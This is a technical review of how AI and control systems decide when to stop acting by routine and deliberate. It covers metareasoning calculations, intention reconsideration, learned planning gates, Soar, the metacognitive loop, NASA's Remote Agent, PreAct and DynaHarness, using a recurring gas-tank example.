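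| Chance of an exception | Act at once | Think first | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8 | 7.6 | −1.2 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The example assumes that thinking never leads the agent to abandon the routine action when it is the right one. If thinking also led the agent to choose the safe action in 10% of normal cases, the gain would be 41*p* − 3 and the threshold would rise to about 7.3%.

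Evidence from a monitor can raise the chance of an exception above the threshold for stopping to think. In the earlier example, where most alarms were false, one alarm raised the chance from 0.1% to about 4.5%, which is just too low to justify thinking with the values used here. Agreement between two independent checks raised it to 69%, at which point thinking is worth about 26.

Unanticipated exceptions are a problem for this calculation because it needs an estimate of *p*. One of the assumptions Liu lists in the chapter is that the agent knows the outcome of each action and is uncertain only about how good that outcome is. The tank's controller violates this assumption because its model is wrong about what opening valve A will do. If the model assigns zero probability to a blocked outlet, the calculated value of thinking is −2 however fast the pressure rises. The estimate of *p* must therefore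 use evidence from outside the model, such as a reading the model cannot explain or a record of how often the routine has failed.

Delay is also more harmful in some cases than in others. If the tank is three minutes from its limit, two minutes of thought may be safe, but four are not. A holding action makes delay less harmful because it leaves more time to think.

An agent can use the same method to decide how long to think. Suppose each minute of thought costs 1 and has a 50% chance of revealing an exception if there is one, which would let the agent avoid the whole loss of 50. With *p* at 10%, the first minute is worth 2.5. If it reveals nothing, *p* falls to about 5.3% and a second minute is worth about 1.3. If that reveals nothing either, a third minute is worth about 0.7, less than it costs, so the agent should act.

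### The regress and how designers avoid it

Deciding whether to think is a kind of thinking and also takes time. An agent could ask whether that decision was worth the effort, then whether asking was worth it, and so on without end.

Even the first step of this regress can cancel the benefit. Suppose the chance of an exception is 1% in nine situations out of ten and 50% in the tenth. Compared with never thinking, thinking loses 1.6 in each safe situation and gains 18 in each risky one, so always thinking gains 0.36 per situation on average. Thinking only in the risky situations would gain 1.8, minus the time and effort of telling them apart. If a perfect test takes 2, the same as thinking, the agent ends up 0.2 worse off than if it had never thought. If the test takes 0.1, the agent gains 1.7.

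Designers therefore usually stop the regress with a test that takes little computation and that the agent runs without considering whether to run it. The test can be a simple rule or can be learned through training. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) developed a method that learns how to choose computations. It was close to optimal at deciding when to stop computing, dividing computation between competing options, and planning. In a simulated emergency-management task, the method was still useful after they counted the time it spent choosing computations.

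Another approach is to do the metareasoning before the agent starts work. *Deciding Whether to Plan to React* (Dabija, 1993) describes a program that examines a plan and decides which possible disruptions need a prepared response. The program adds a branch to the plan for a very likely disruption that needs an elaborate response. It prepares a quick reaction for a less likely disruption that would be disastrous and leave little time to respond. This reaction only has to stabilise the situation so that the agent can make a new plan. The program prepares nothing for disruptions that are neither very likely nor urgent, and the agent deals with them if they happen. Dabija applied this method to driving, anaesthesia and intensive care. The method saves thinking time when time is scarcest, but it can only sort disruptions that somebody has already listed.

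### When to reopen a settled intention

An agent in the middle of a plan faces a similar choice. Philosophers use *intention* to mean a commitment to a future action, and one function of an intention is to save the agent from weighing the same options again. The philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack built this idea into a design for artificial agents, in which a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan and an override lets some of them through to deliberation.

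In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani describes someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York. A favourite artist then announces a concert near home. The traveller may reconsider the trip and still decide to go. But a traveller who reconsidered at every piece of news would never prepare for the trip.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by filling holes, and new holes appear while it is on its way to others. A "cautious" agent deliberated at every tick, a "bold" one only after finishing its current plan, and others at intermediate intervals. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation,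 and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated and extended these experiments in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Strongly committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was largest at moderate rates of change and was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rates.

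Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is time to consider them, so filtering them out helps little. As the world speeds up, deliberation uses more of the available time, but ignoring a good opportunity also does more harm. Kinny and Georgeff found that frequent reconsideration was better in the fastest worlds, but Pollack did not. The override may explain the difference, because it let Pollack's committed agents consider an option that looked important enough, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents had to finish their plans first.

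Agents that reconsider at fixed intervals do so whether or not anything has changed. Pollack and Marc Ringuette had earlier used a more selective override, which let the agent consider a new hole only if it was worth enough points more than the current target. Cariani objects that this works only when points are what matters. Suppose an agent has to reach 100 points as soon as possible, has 98, and is walking towards a distant hole worth 10. If a hole worth 3 opens next to the agent, it should take that one, but the override will not let the agent consider it.

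Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would solve this, but Cariani points out that making that comparison is nearly all of deliberation. The override must take much less effort than the deliberation it controls, or the agent might as well always deliberate. It must also be imperfect, since a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

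Cariani's proposal is to compare options only on features that the agent can check at almost no cost, such as a hole's value and its distance. The agent reopens an intention if an alternative is better on at least one of these features by more than a set threshold:

*d*<sub>i</sub>(alternative) − *d*<sub>i</sub>(current) > τ<sub>i</sub>,

where *d*<sub>i</sub> scores an option on feature *i* and τ<sub>i</sub> is that feature's threshold. This is cheap and can apply to many tasks, but Cariani has not tested it in simulations.

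How well the test handles a silent exception depends on the features it uses. Suppose the tank's controller has committed to valve A and can quickly compare the valves on their rated outflow and on whether they recover the gas. A equals B on the first and is better on the second, so the controller will never reconsider, even if debris blocks A. If the features also include the measured change in the amount of gas, A shows a rise of 5 units a minute against an expected fall of 3 for B, which is a large enough difference to reopen the decision.

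### Learning when to plan

Some recent systems learn when to plan instead of following a hand-designed test. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) combine a fast neural policy with a planner that searches ahead for a good sequence of actions. They trained the policy to imitate the planner on half of the tasks, so it often did badly on the rest. A third component, the switch, chooses at each decision point between the policy's next action and a short, medium or long plan. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit for each step of the plan. The switch learns by trial and error to reach the goal in as little time as possible.

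The switch receives only the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a measure of the policy's uncertainty, along with the same information from the last few decisions. If it received a full description of the situation, it could also fail in situations unlike those in its training. The policy consists of four networks, and its uncertainty is measured by how much their outputs differ or how evenly they spread probability across the possible actions.

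Labiosa and Hanna tested the switch in five simulated environments, comparing it with agents that always reacted or always used plans of one length.

| Environment | Time with learned switch | Time when always reacting | Time with best fixed plan length | Reactive share of switch's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
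| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned switch was fastest in every environment, though only slightly in two. Without the uncertainty measure, the average time rose from 24.1 to 36.8, and without the history it rose to 43.5. The history probably helps because a policy can be confident but stuck, and the history shows whether the agent is getting closer to the goal.

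The switch also planned less often as the penalty for planning rose, much as Russell and Wefald's formula would recommend. When Labiosa and Hanna added randomness to the results of actions, the reactive share rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly because long plans became less reliable. In another experiment, the policy kept learning from the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the switch called the planner less often and eventually stopped, much as people no longer need to work out a task they have practised.

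These were favourable conditions for a switch. Half the tasks were unfamiliar to the policy, so exceptions were far more common than in most real work. The planner had a perfect model of the environment and therefore could not make the controller's mistake about valve A. Nothing else moved while the agent was planning, and the agent could not interrupt a plan once it had begun.

### Thinking while the game continues

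*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) removed the need to pause while deliberating. A small, fast model played the shooting game Doom by choosing a command every half second, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A gate triggered a slower reasoning model when the fast model was unsure for three decisions in a row or when it showed signs of being stuck, such as standing still, repeating one command or reaching no new part of the map for 15 seconds. The fast model kept playing until the reasoning model made a choice, which then overrode the fast model's own.

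Bailo first tested the uncertainty signal without the time pressure, on 600 questions about which command to choose. One fast model chose correctly 56% of the time. When the reasoning model answered the 30% of questions on which the fast model was least confident, accuracy rose to 75%, compared with 69% for the reasoning model alone. Two other fast models were slightly more accurate than the first, but sending their least confident questions to the reasoning model worked no better than sending random ones, because their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The first model's gain fell by about half when Bailo shuffled the order of the options.

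A model's confidence can be useful even if it doesn't identify individual mistakes. The first model was nearly always right about fights and always wrong about when to go to the exit. Its confidence was high for fights and low for exits, but within each kind of question it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a gate based on confidence can detect a type of situation that the model handles badly, but not an unusual case that looks like one the model handles well.

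The results in the game itself were weaker. Bailo ran 33 three-minute games, three for each arrangement, and no agent reached the exit. The most informative comparison used the same gate but replaced the reasoning with a fixed command to explore.

| Arrangement | Areas of the map reached | Doors opened | Deaths per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Gate, then reasoning | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
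| Gate, then "explore" | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The fixed command covered as much ground as the reasoning and opened slightly more doors. Most of the gain on those two measures therefore came from interrupting the routine and sticking with something else, rather than from working out what to do. Reasoning may have prevented some deaths, though three games per arrangement are too few to be sure. Estimates of the value of thinking should also compare it with whatever else the agent could do with little computation when it detects trouble, because a simple fallback sometimes provides much of the benefit.

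The reasoning model was also slow and worked from poor information. In arrangements that stuck to its plans, the image behind a plan was typically 9 to 29 seconds old when the plan began. Bailo had told the model that some doors need keys, but the game's description did not report whether a door was locked. A closed door stopped a plan in 25 cases, and in 17 of them the model concluded that it needed a key. It chose to open the door only once.

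### Gates for language models

Language models can also learn when to reason. In *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026), a fast model answers a mathematics problem first. A trained controller then uses the question, the answer and signs of the fast model's confidence to predict how much a slower reasoning model would improve the result and how much computing it would use. The controller calls the slow model if the predicted improvement, minus a penalty for the predicted computing, exceeds a threshold. This score is derived from the difference in utility between calling the slow model and keeping the fast answer. The computing used for the fast answer cancels out because it has already been used in both cases.

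On 5,000 test problems, the controller called the slow model for 410 (8.2%), and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. Calling the slow model for 410 problems at random lowered accuracy to 46.76%. The published percentages imply that the controller's calls corrected about 111 wrong answers and made about 60 right answers wrong, while random calls corrected about 55 and made about 112 wrong. The assumption that thinking never spoils a good answer therefore fails here, and whether thinking helps overall depends on which problems it is used for.

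Even the well-chosen slow calls were not worthwhile by He and Feng's own measure. The average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the system generated per problem rose from about 5 to 519. After a deduction for token use, the system scored 0.4731, compared with 0.4789 for always giving the fast answer. He and Feng had chosen the threshold to maximise accuracy within a limit on slow calls, so the result would suit someone who cares more about correct answers than about how much computing they take.

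Agents that take many steps can also save effort when reasoning from an earlier step still covers the current one. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called RACE that makes use of this. RACE takes a successful run and tests removing the reasoning at each step after the first. If the original actions at that step and every later one remain almost as probable without the reasoning, RACE marks it as unnecessary. It then trains the model to skip such reasoning.

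Cheng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model after standard training. On four sets of tasks, the two versions' success rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but the first used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens. It skipped reasoning before about 70% of its actions in simulated science experiments and 56% in online shopping, but only 6% when it had to search for information.

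This is a large reduction on ordinary tasks, but the training signal may undervalue checks for rare exceptions. If an agent considers whether valve A's outlet is clear and finds that it is, the check does not change the action. RACE could therefore mark the check as unnecessary in every successful run where the outlet was clear, although the agent would need it in the one run where the outlet was blocked. Success rates on standard tasks would not show whether the trained model had lost such checks. Inserting faults, as in the experiments with unreliable tools, would be a better test.

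### Running fast and slow processes together

Bailo describes several designs that avoid the choice by running the slow process all the time. AgileThinker runs a reactive process and a planning process in parallel, and the reactive process can read the planner's unfinished reasoning. DPT-Agent, which works with people in real time, runs a slow reflective component alongside a simple fast one. GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, runs its slow component at a fixed rate.

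The main advantage is that no gate has to detect an exception before reasoning can begin. A slow process that regularly checked the tank might detect the blocked outlet even if every monitor had missed it. The fast process also keeps acting, so the main downside of thinking is the computing it uses. If that came to 0.5 per action instead of the 2 in the earlier example, thinking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an exception exceeded 1.25%.

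That calculation holds only if the slow process finishes before the routine action causes damage. The tank's pressure rises gradually, which leaves a few minutes for this. In Labiosa and Hanna's box-pushing task, a box pushed into the wrong corner may be impossible to get out, so a planner may discover the mistake too late to fix it. An agent needs to pause before an action like that, even if it has a slow process running alongside.

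A gate may also save less computation than its designer hopes. In the Doom games where the agent kept to the reasoning model's plans, that model ran for 38% to 70% of the time, even though it started only when the gate opened. Bailo did not test a version in which the model ran continuously, so the games do not show whether the gate missed moments when thinking would have helped.

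## How have machines been built to make the switch?

Once a machine has detected an exception and begun to deliberate, it needs knowledge to reason with and a way to turn its conclusion into action. It can also store the conclusion so that the same exception is routine next time. Engineers have combined these parts in very different ways since the 1980s, and their choices determine which exceptions a machine can handle and whether it improves with experience.

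### Soar: reasoning when the rules do not decide

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed set of memories and processes on which people build programs for particular tasks. A possible action in a Soar program is called an *operator*, and separate rules propose it, compare it with other operators and carry it out. These rules fire in parallel, so they can propose several operators at once, but Soar selects only one (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*).

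An *impasse* occurs if the rules propose no operator, if they propose several without settling which is best, or if Soar selects an operator that no rule can carry out. Soar then creates a *substate*, a temporary workspace that records the type of impasse and keeps a link to the original problem. Soar continues to propose and select operators in the substate, now to resolve the impasse. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates another substate inside the first.

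When the reasoning produces a result, a process called *chunking* works back through the rules and memories that led to it and creates a new rule that links the relevant features of the original situation directly to the result. Soar deletes the substate once the impasse is resolved. In similar situations later, the new rule supplies the answer, so no impasse occurs.

Suppose the gas tank's controller runs on Soar and chooses once a minute how to drain the tank. Its rules propose "use A" and "use B" whenever the pressure is high, but nothing ranks the two.

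1. The pressure rises past the threshold, and the rules propose both operators.
2. Soar cannot choose between them, so it creates a substate.
3. In the substate, the program reasons from the facts about the tank, as the engineer did, and concludes that A is better.
4. Soar applies this preference to the original choice and selects A, and another rule sends the command to open the valve.
5. Chunking stores a rule: if the pressure is high and the choice is between A and B, prefer A.

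From then on, the controller opens A without reasoning. When debris blocks A's outlet, the rules still propose both valves, the learned rule prefers A, and the command goes out every minute while the gas rises by 5 units. There is no impasse because every step of the selection succeeds, and the learned rule, like the engineer's, doesn't check the outlet. Learning has also removed a chance to notice the problem. Before chunking, every high reading caused an impasse, and the program could have examined the gauge while reasoning.

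A designer can turn this silent exception into an impasse, for example by adding a rule that prefers any alternative to an operator whose last result was unexpected. This rule contradicts the learned preference for A, so Soar cannot choose and creates a substate. The program can then diagnose the blockage from the facts, reject A and use B. Chunking stores that response for the next time the gas rises by 5 units a minute with A open. Soar can therefore handle the exception well, but only after someone has added a rule to monitor results.

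Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, used impasses to decide when a program should ask a person for help. Their agent, Instructo-Soar, learned robot tasks from instructions in ordinary English. If someone told it to push a green button and it had no procedure for that, it asked how, followed the answer step by step and learned the procedure. Some earlier systems had asked the instructor to approve every step. Relying on impasses meant that the agent asked fewer questions as it learned more, but Huffman and Laird acknowledge that not every gap in knowledge produces an impasse. For example, the agent may perform a task correctly but inefficiently. Gaps can also be dangerous. In their sample dialogue, the instructor warns the agent never to grasp red blocks because they are explosive. An agent that already knew how to grasp blocks would not have reached an impasse, so it would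 have had no reason to ask about red ones.

ACT-R, an architecture developed mainly to model human thinking, has no equivalent of Soar's impasse. It selects one rule by how well the rule matches and how useful it has been, and it doesn't signal when it finds none. ACT-R also turns experience into new rules, but it does so by merging two rules that fire one after the other. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R has to create it several times before using it in place of the original pair. Soar uses a new rule immediately. To model how people learn procedures, Laird and others had to change Soar so that it also learned a rule several times before using it.

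Both architectures can also abandon a failing rule gradually by learning from rewards. Suppose the rules for opening A and B have utilities of 10 and 7, and each use moves a rule's utility a fifth of the way towards the resulting reward. If opening A now brings no reward, its utility falls to 8 after the first attempt and 6.4 after the second. That is below B's utility, so the program tries B on the third attempt. The program doesn't need to detect or explain the blockage, but somebody must have defined a reward that depends on the pressure, and the tank must survive two failures.

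### The metacognitive loop

In 2005, Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed giving machines a separate component, the *metacognitive loop*, that watches for problems in the machine's own performance. It detects when something departs from expectations, assesses what kind of problem this might be, and guides a response. A machine that cannot work out what is wrong may still do better by asking for help, trying something else, or giving up and working on another task.

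In a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a driverless vehicle kept trying to drive through a fence that its sensors did not detect. A monitor with no information about fences could still have detected that the vehicle was not moving forward when it should have been. In another case, operators told a satellite to turn towards an object in space but forgot to include a command to turn back. Its antenna then pointed away from Earth, so they could not send a correction. If the satellite had been designed to expect regular contact with Earth, the loss of contact could have triggered a turn back.

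In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) argue that a system can monitor its own performance more easily than it can monitor the world. A system has relatively few performance measures, and any change in the world that matters, even one nobody foresaw, should eventually affect at least one of them.

They also describe a program that moves trains in response to spoken or typed requests. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York, and the program sends one of several trains standing in Boston. The user says no and repeats the request. The original program sends the same train again. With the loop added, the program notes the contradiction, assesses it as a possible mistake about which train the user meant, and sends a different one. If there are no other trains in Boston, it asks for the train's name.

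### Changing the rewards halfway through

To measure the benefit, Anderson and colleagues used an agent that learned by trial and error on a grid of 64 squares. Two opposite corners gave rewards, some of them negative. For every move from every square, the agent stored an estimate of the reward the move would eventually lead to. It usually made the move with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it moved at random. After moving from square *s* to square *s*′ by move *a*, it updated its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*):

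new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.5 × [*r* + 0.9 × max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) is the highest estimate for any move *b* from the new square. The factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. The table of estimates is a compiled policy.

After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards and let the agent continue for another 10,000. They tested 22 changes, 20 times each, and measured the agent's average reward as a share of the best possible average. An ordinary agent eventually adapts because it never stops updating its estimates, but it did worse after larger changes. The researchers compared it with five versions that had a metacognitive loop, each of which responded after detecting three anomalies.

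| Response | Share of best possible reward after the change | Share in the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Discard all estimates and start over | 0.545 | – |
| Start over, with more sensitive detection | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Move at random 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| The same, but falling steadily from 80% to 5% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Choose the response according to severity | 0.567 | – |

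Starting over helped after large changes, such as swapping rewards of 10 and −10, because nearly everything the agent had learned was now wrong. It did harm after small changes, such as swapping rewards of 19 and 21, because the agent lost time relearning estimates that were still good. The more sensitive detector reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor problems, sometimes discarding three or four policies in a single run. Random exploration reduced rewards at first but improved them once the agent had learned the new layout.

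The best version scored each anomaly from 1 to 4 by how serious it seemed. If the scores of three anomalies added up to more than 7, the agent started over. Otherwise it temporarily explored more, with a larger increase for a higher total. It then waited 2,000 moves before responding to anything else, to give the remedy time to work.

Even this version sometimes misjudged a large change, because the routine limits the evidence the monitor receives. If a corner that used to give a penalty starts giving a reward, an agent that has learned to avoid the corner will find the reward only by accident. Similarly, a controller that never opens valve B cannot detect that somebody has connected it to a recovery vessel.

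The gain from 0.530 to 0.567 is modest, about 7%, and the researchers developed the successive versions on the same set of changes. The agent also responded by relearning through trial and error, not by reasoning from facts. This is reasonable when an agent can tolerate thousands of mistakes, but it would be useless when a tank is three minutes from its limit.

### Remote Agent: diagnosing faults from a model

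In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Spacecraft normally follow detailed lists of timed commands from the ground. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids for navigation, and planned how to achieve them. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) contrast it with traditional software and expert systems, which execute instructions or rules without representing the result they are meant to achieve. Remote Agent used general reasoning programs and a model of the spacecraft's parts and their behavior.

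The program had three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive broke the tasks into commands, and a diagnostic program, Livingstone, worked out the spacecraft's condition. After each command, Livingstone predicted what the sensors should show. When the executive switched on the camera, for example, the readings from a switch sensor and a current sensor should both have been consistent with the camera being on. If they were not, Livingstone searched its model for the most likely failures that would explain the readings. It then used the same model to find the least costly reachable state that met the executive's requirements, and recommended the first step towards it.

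In such a model of the gas tank, A's outlet might be clear or blocked, the inflow normal or doubled, and the gauge working or broken. When the gauge shows a rise of 5 units after A opens, a doubled inflow alone doesn't fit, because the rise would then be only 2. A blockage fits exactly, and a broken gauge could show anything. If blockages are ten times as common as broken gauges, the best diagnosis is a blockage, and the repair is to open B. Nobody had to write a rule for this case, but if the engineer had left "blocked" out of the model, a broken gauge would be the only single fault that fitted, and the program would settle on that diagnosis while the pressure kept rising.

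Remote Agent had two ways of recovering from a fault. Where possible, the executive reset a device, repeated a command or used a backup while the original task stayed active. The planner left some spare time in each task for such repairs. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby mode and requested a new plan from the planner. Standby was essential because the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan.

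### What happened in flight

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the flight. Remote Agent took control on 17 May for a planned two-day test. The engineers had set up several simulated faults that looked real to the program. In the first, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off, failed, abandoned its plan and made a new one in which the camera stayed on.

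The planner was also tested by accident. Soon after the start, the engineers saw it searching in a different order than it had on the ground. They later found that the spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from the one in their tests, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, whereas a stored list of commands for the original targets could not have adapted to the change.

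On Tuesday morning the program failed to turn off the ion engine. The spacecraft was healthy, but two processes inside the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard to keep the two from interfering, and the fault depended on which process ran first. The processes had run thousands of times on the ground without getting stuck. The engineers sent low-level commands to find out more, then ended the test with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

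That night they spent about ten hours designing and testing a six-hour replacement. They had also written a fix for the fault, but the mission's managers thought it had not been tested enough to send to the spacecraft, so the fault was still in the program when the second test began on Friday 21 May. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a news release from the laboratory that ran the mission, Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that seemed to have failed. It then determined that a sensor was faulty, rather than the device it was measuring, and detected a thruster stuck in the "off" position.

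A second real problem occurred during this test. Other software on the spacecraft failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent halted the engine's startup. From then on, Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and the program completed the remaining 30% of its objectives.

The experiment showed that a machine could diagnose faults and replan on a working spacecraft. But the engineers had chosen the simulated faults in advance, and the most serious real fault was in the executive, which the model of the spacecraft did not cover. People noticed that the engine was still running, found the cause and decided what to do. They had also prepared procedures in case the planner failed to find a plan in time, which their ground tests had shown would happen at about 0.5% of possible starting times.

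Remote Agent did not learn new rules from faults. After a fault, it kept an updated estimate of the spacecraft's condition, which affected later plans, but its model stayed as the engineers had written it. If the same fault occurred again, Remote Agent would have to diagnose it again.

### PreAct: replaying a program and checking the screen

Agents that operate ordinary software through its screen have the opposite problem. They typically reason about every click, even in a task they completed the day before. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that compiles a successful run into a short program and replays it the next time the task comes up. The program is a *state machine*, a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. In each state, the system checks the screen before it acts.

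One program came from a run in which a language-model agent added a contact named Emilia Gonzalez to a phone. PreAct replaced the names and number with blanks, so the program can add any contact.

| Check on the screen | Action if the check succeeds |
|---|---|
| The button for a new contact is visible | Tap it |
| The "First name" field is visible | Type the first name |
| The "Last name" field is visible | Type the last name |
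| The "Phone" field is visible | Type the number |
| The "Mobile" label is visible | Tap it |
| The "Save" button is visible | Tap it |

If a check fails, perhaps because an unfamiliar message has covered the form, PreAct stops the replay and returns control to the full agent, which continues from the current screen. If the agent succeeds, PreAct compiles the new run into a program, which may replace the old one.

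A successful replay uses no language model. On a set of web tasks, replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the same task again. But compiling and checking a program takes longer than the original run, adding 162% to the time on the phone and 217% on a desktop computer. Li writes that the first repetition makes up for the extra time, but if the speedup on those devices matches the one on the web, it would take two repetitions on the phone and three on the desktop.

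The checks in the contact program detect a missing button more reliably than a failed action. After typing the first name, the program checks only that the "Last name" field is visible, which is probably true whether or not the typing worked. Li found a program for this task that completed every step and pressed "Save" but created no contact, because it had not filled in one of the fields properly. This is a silent exception, and an agent that relied on the program would repeat the failure every time.

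PreAct therefore tests each new program before storing it. It resets the phone or computer, runs the program from the beginning and uses the benchmark's scoring program to check whether the task was completed. Li measured the value of this test by having the agent attempt the same tasks twice, first with an empty store and then with any programs it had stored.

| Tasks | Change in tasks solved, with test before storage | Change without test | Difference |
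|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (15 tasks) | +1.2 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| Desktop (6 tasks) | +0.2 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
| Web (12 tasks) | −4.0 | −5.75 | 1.75 |

Without the test, experience made the agent worse on all three sets, because faulty programs replaced a capable reasoner. The web result was poor even with the test. Many of the web tasks involved getting information from a page, and the test rejected about 83% of the programs. PreAct then had nothing to replay, and at first it did not call the full agent either. When Li had PreAct call the full agent in these cases, the loss shrank from 4.0 tasks to 1.0, about the same as for a rival system that records and replays actions without checking them.

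The checks during replay made much less difference. Removing them reduced the number of phone tasks solved by an average of 0.67 out of 15 over three pairs of runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Li points out that little goes wrong in the middle of such short tasks. These results therefore don't show how much the checks would help in a changing environment, where they should matter most.

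Testing by repetition also has drawbacks outside a benchmark. Repeating "send the payment" sends a second payment, and there is usually no scoring program to confirm that a task worked. Stored programs can also hinder the agent on unfamiliar tasks. In one case, PreAct chose a program for the Chrome browser for a task in the email program Thunderbird, because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message". With programs from six desktop tasks in its store, the agent solved about 56% of 30 new tasks, compared with about 67% in a single run without stored programs.

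### DynaHarness: a robot with a slow reasoner on demand

A robot has less time than a phone agent, because objects can slip or fall while it reasons. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes a system that divides the work by speed. A small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, runs only on request and suggests the next action, such as pushing a plate to the stove. A simpler program, the governor, makes a decision twice a second. The controller that moves the robot runs 20 times a second.

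The slow model outputs an action and an object but no positions. The governor works out the positions and checks whether the action is possible. If it is, the governor limits the number of steps and how long the command remains valid. While the robot moves, the governor checks for lack of progress and for danger. It can let the robot continue, start a recovery movement, substitute another action or request a new plan from the slow model.

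In one simulated trial, the robot had to push a plate to the front of the stove. At step 10, the governor rejected the push and had the robot pick the plate up and put it down instead. The robot had carried the plate over by step 144 and completed the task at step 245, within the 300-step limit. A neural policy working alone failed from the same starting position. The governor did not need the slow model for this switch because it already had a suitable alternative.

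The main test used a simulated benchmark in which the instructions or the positions of objects differed from those the neural policy had learned. From 800 new starting positions, the full system, which could use the neural policy as one of its skills, succeeded 75.2% of the time, while the policy alone succeeded 17.5% of the time.

Further tests help explain the improvement. In another 800 trials, the full system succeeded 74.0% of the time. With the same skills but only basic replanning after each step, it succeeded 63.9% of the time, and with a fixed sequence of actions, 63.8%, so close supervision added about 10 percentage points. Removing seven hand-designed skills for handling objects reduced success to 16.6%, roughly the level of the neural policy alone, so most of the improvement depended on having good alternatives to switch to. Using a much stronger language model as the slow reasoner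 raised success only from 75% to 80% in 40 trials, a difference of two trials.

In simulation, the governor also received a signal from the benchmark's own success test when a task was complete, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. In trials with a real robot and cameras, the system succeeded in 9 out of 10 attempts at one pick-and-place task, 8 out of 10 at stacking cups, 7 out of 10 at moving bread, and 7 out of 10 at putting an object in a drawer. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 40 attempts.

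The system improves only between trials. It records every command, including those the governor rejected, and a diagnostic program uses the record to find the earliest stage at which something went wrong. A failure might come from the plan, the estimated position of an object or the movement itself, and its source determines which skill or mechanism to revise. A revision enters the library only if it doesn't reduce the total number of successes in repeated trials, doesn't increase failures caused by the system and doesn't make the system fail at tasks the neural policy could already do. Four successive versions succeeded from 60.9%, 65.9%, 74.2% and 75.2% of the new starting positions, so the revisions also helped outside the trials used to develop the system.

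### What each system can catch and what it keeps

These systems would respond differently to the blocked outlet, depending on what their designers had told them to check.

| System | What triggers the switch | How it could miss the blocked outlet | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | The rules do not settle what to do | The rules agree on using A | A new rule, ready for immediate use |
| Metacognitive loop (2006 agent) | Rewards differ from expectations | The reward does not depend on the pressure | Estimates from further trial and error |
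| Remote Agent | Readings contradict the model's prediction | The model predicts the valve's position but not the pressure | An updated estimate of the equipment's condition |
| PreAct | The screen fails a check | The program checks only for the words "valve open" | A program that has passed a test run |
| DynaHarness | A command is impossible, stalls or reaches its limit | The command counts as complete once the valve opens | Revised skills that have passed repeated trials |

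Remote Agent's reasoning is the most general, because it can use its model to diagnose combinations of faults that nobody listed, as long as the model includes each part's possible failures. Soar can learn a rule from one episode of reasoning, but the rule will repeat any mistake in that reasoning. PreAct reduces this risk by testing what it has learned against the environment. The three approaches are complementary, and a machine could in principle diagnose a fault from a model, compile the repair and test the result before storing it.

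Current language agents rarely combine all the parts of Soar's method. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general platforms for language agents and 42 more specialised systems. They found modern examples of each part, but no single system that identified the type of impasse, worked on it in a separate workspace and compiled the solution. They propose testing the combination but do not claim that it would perform better.

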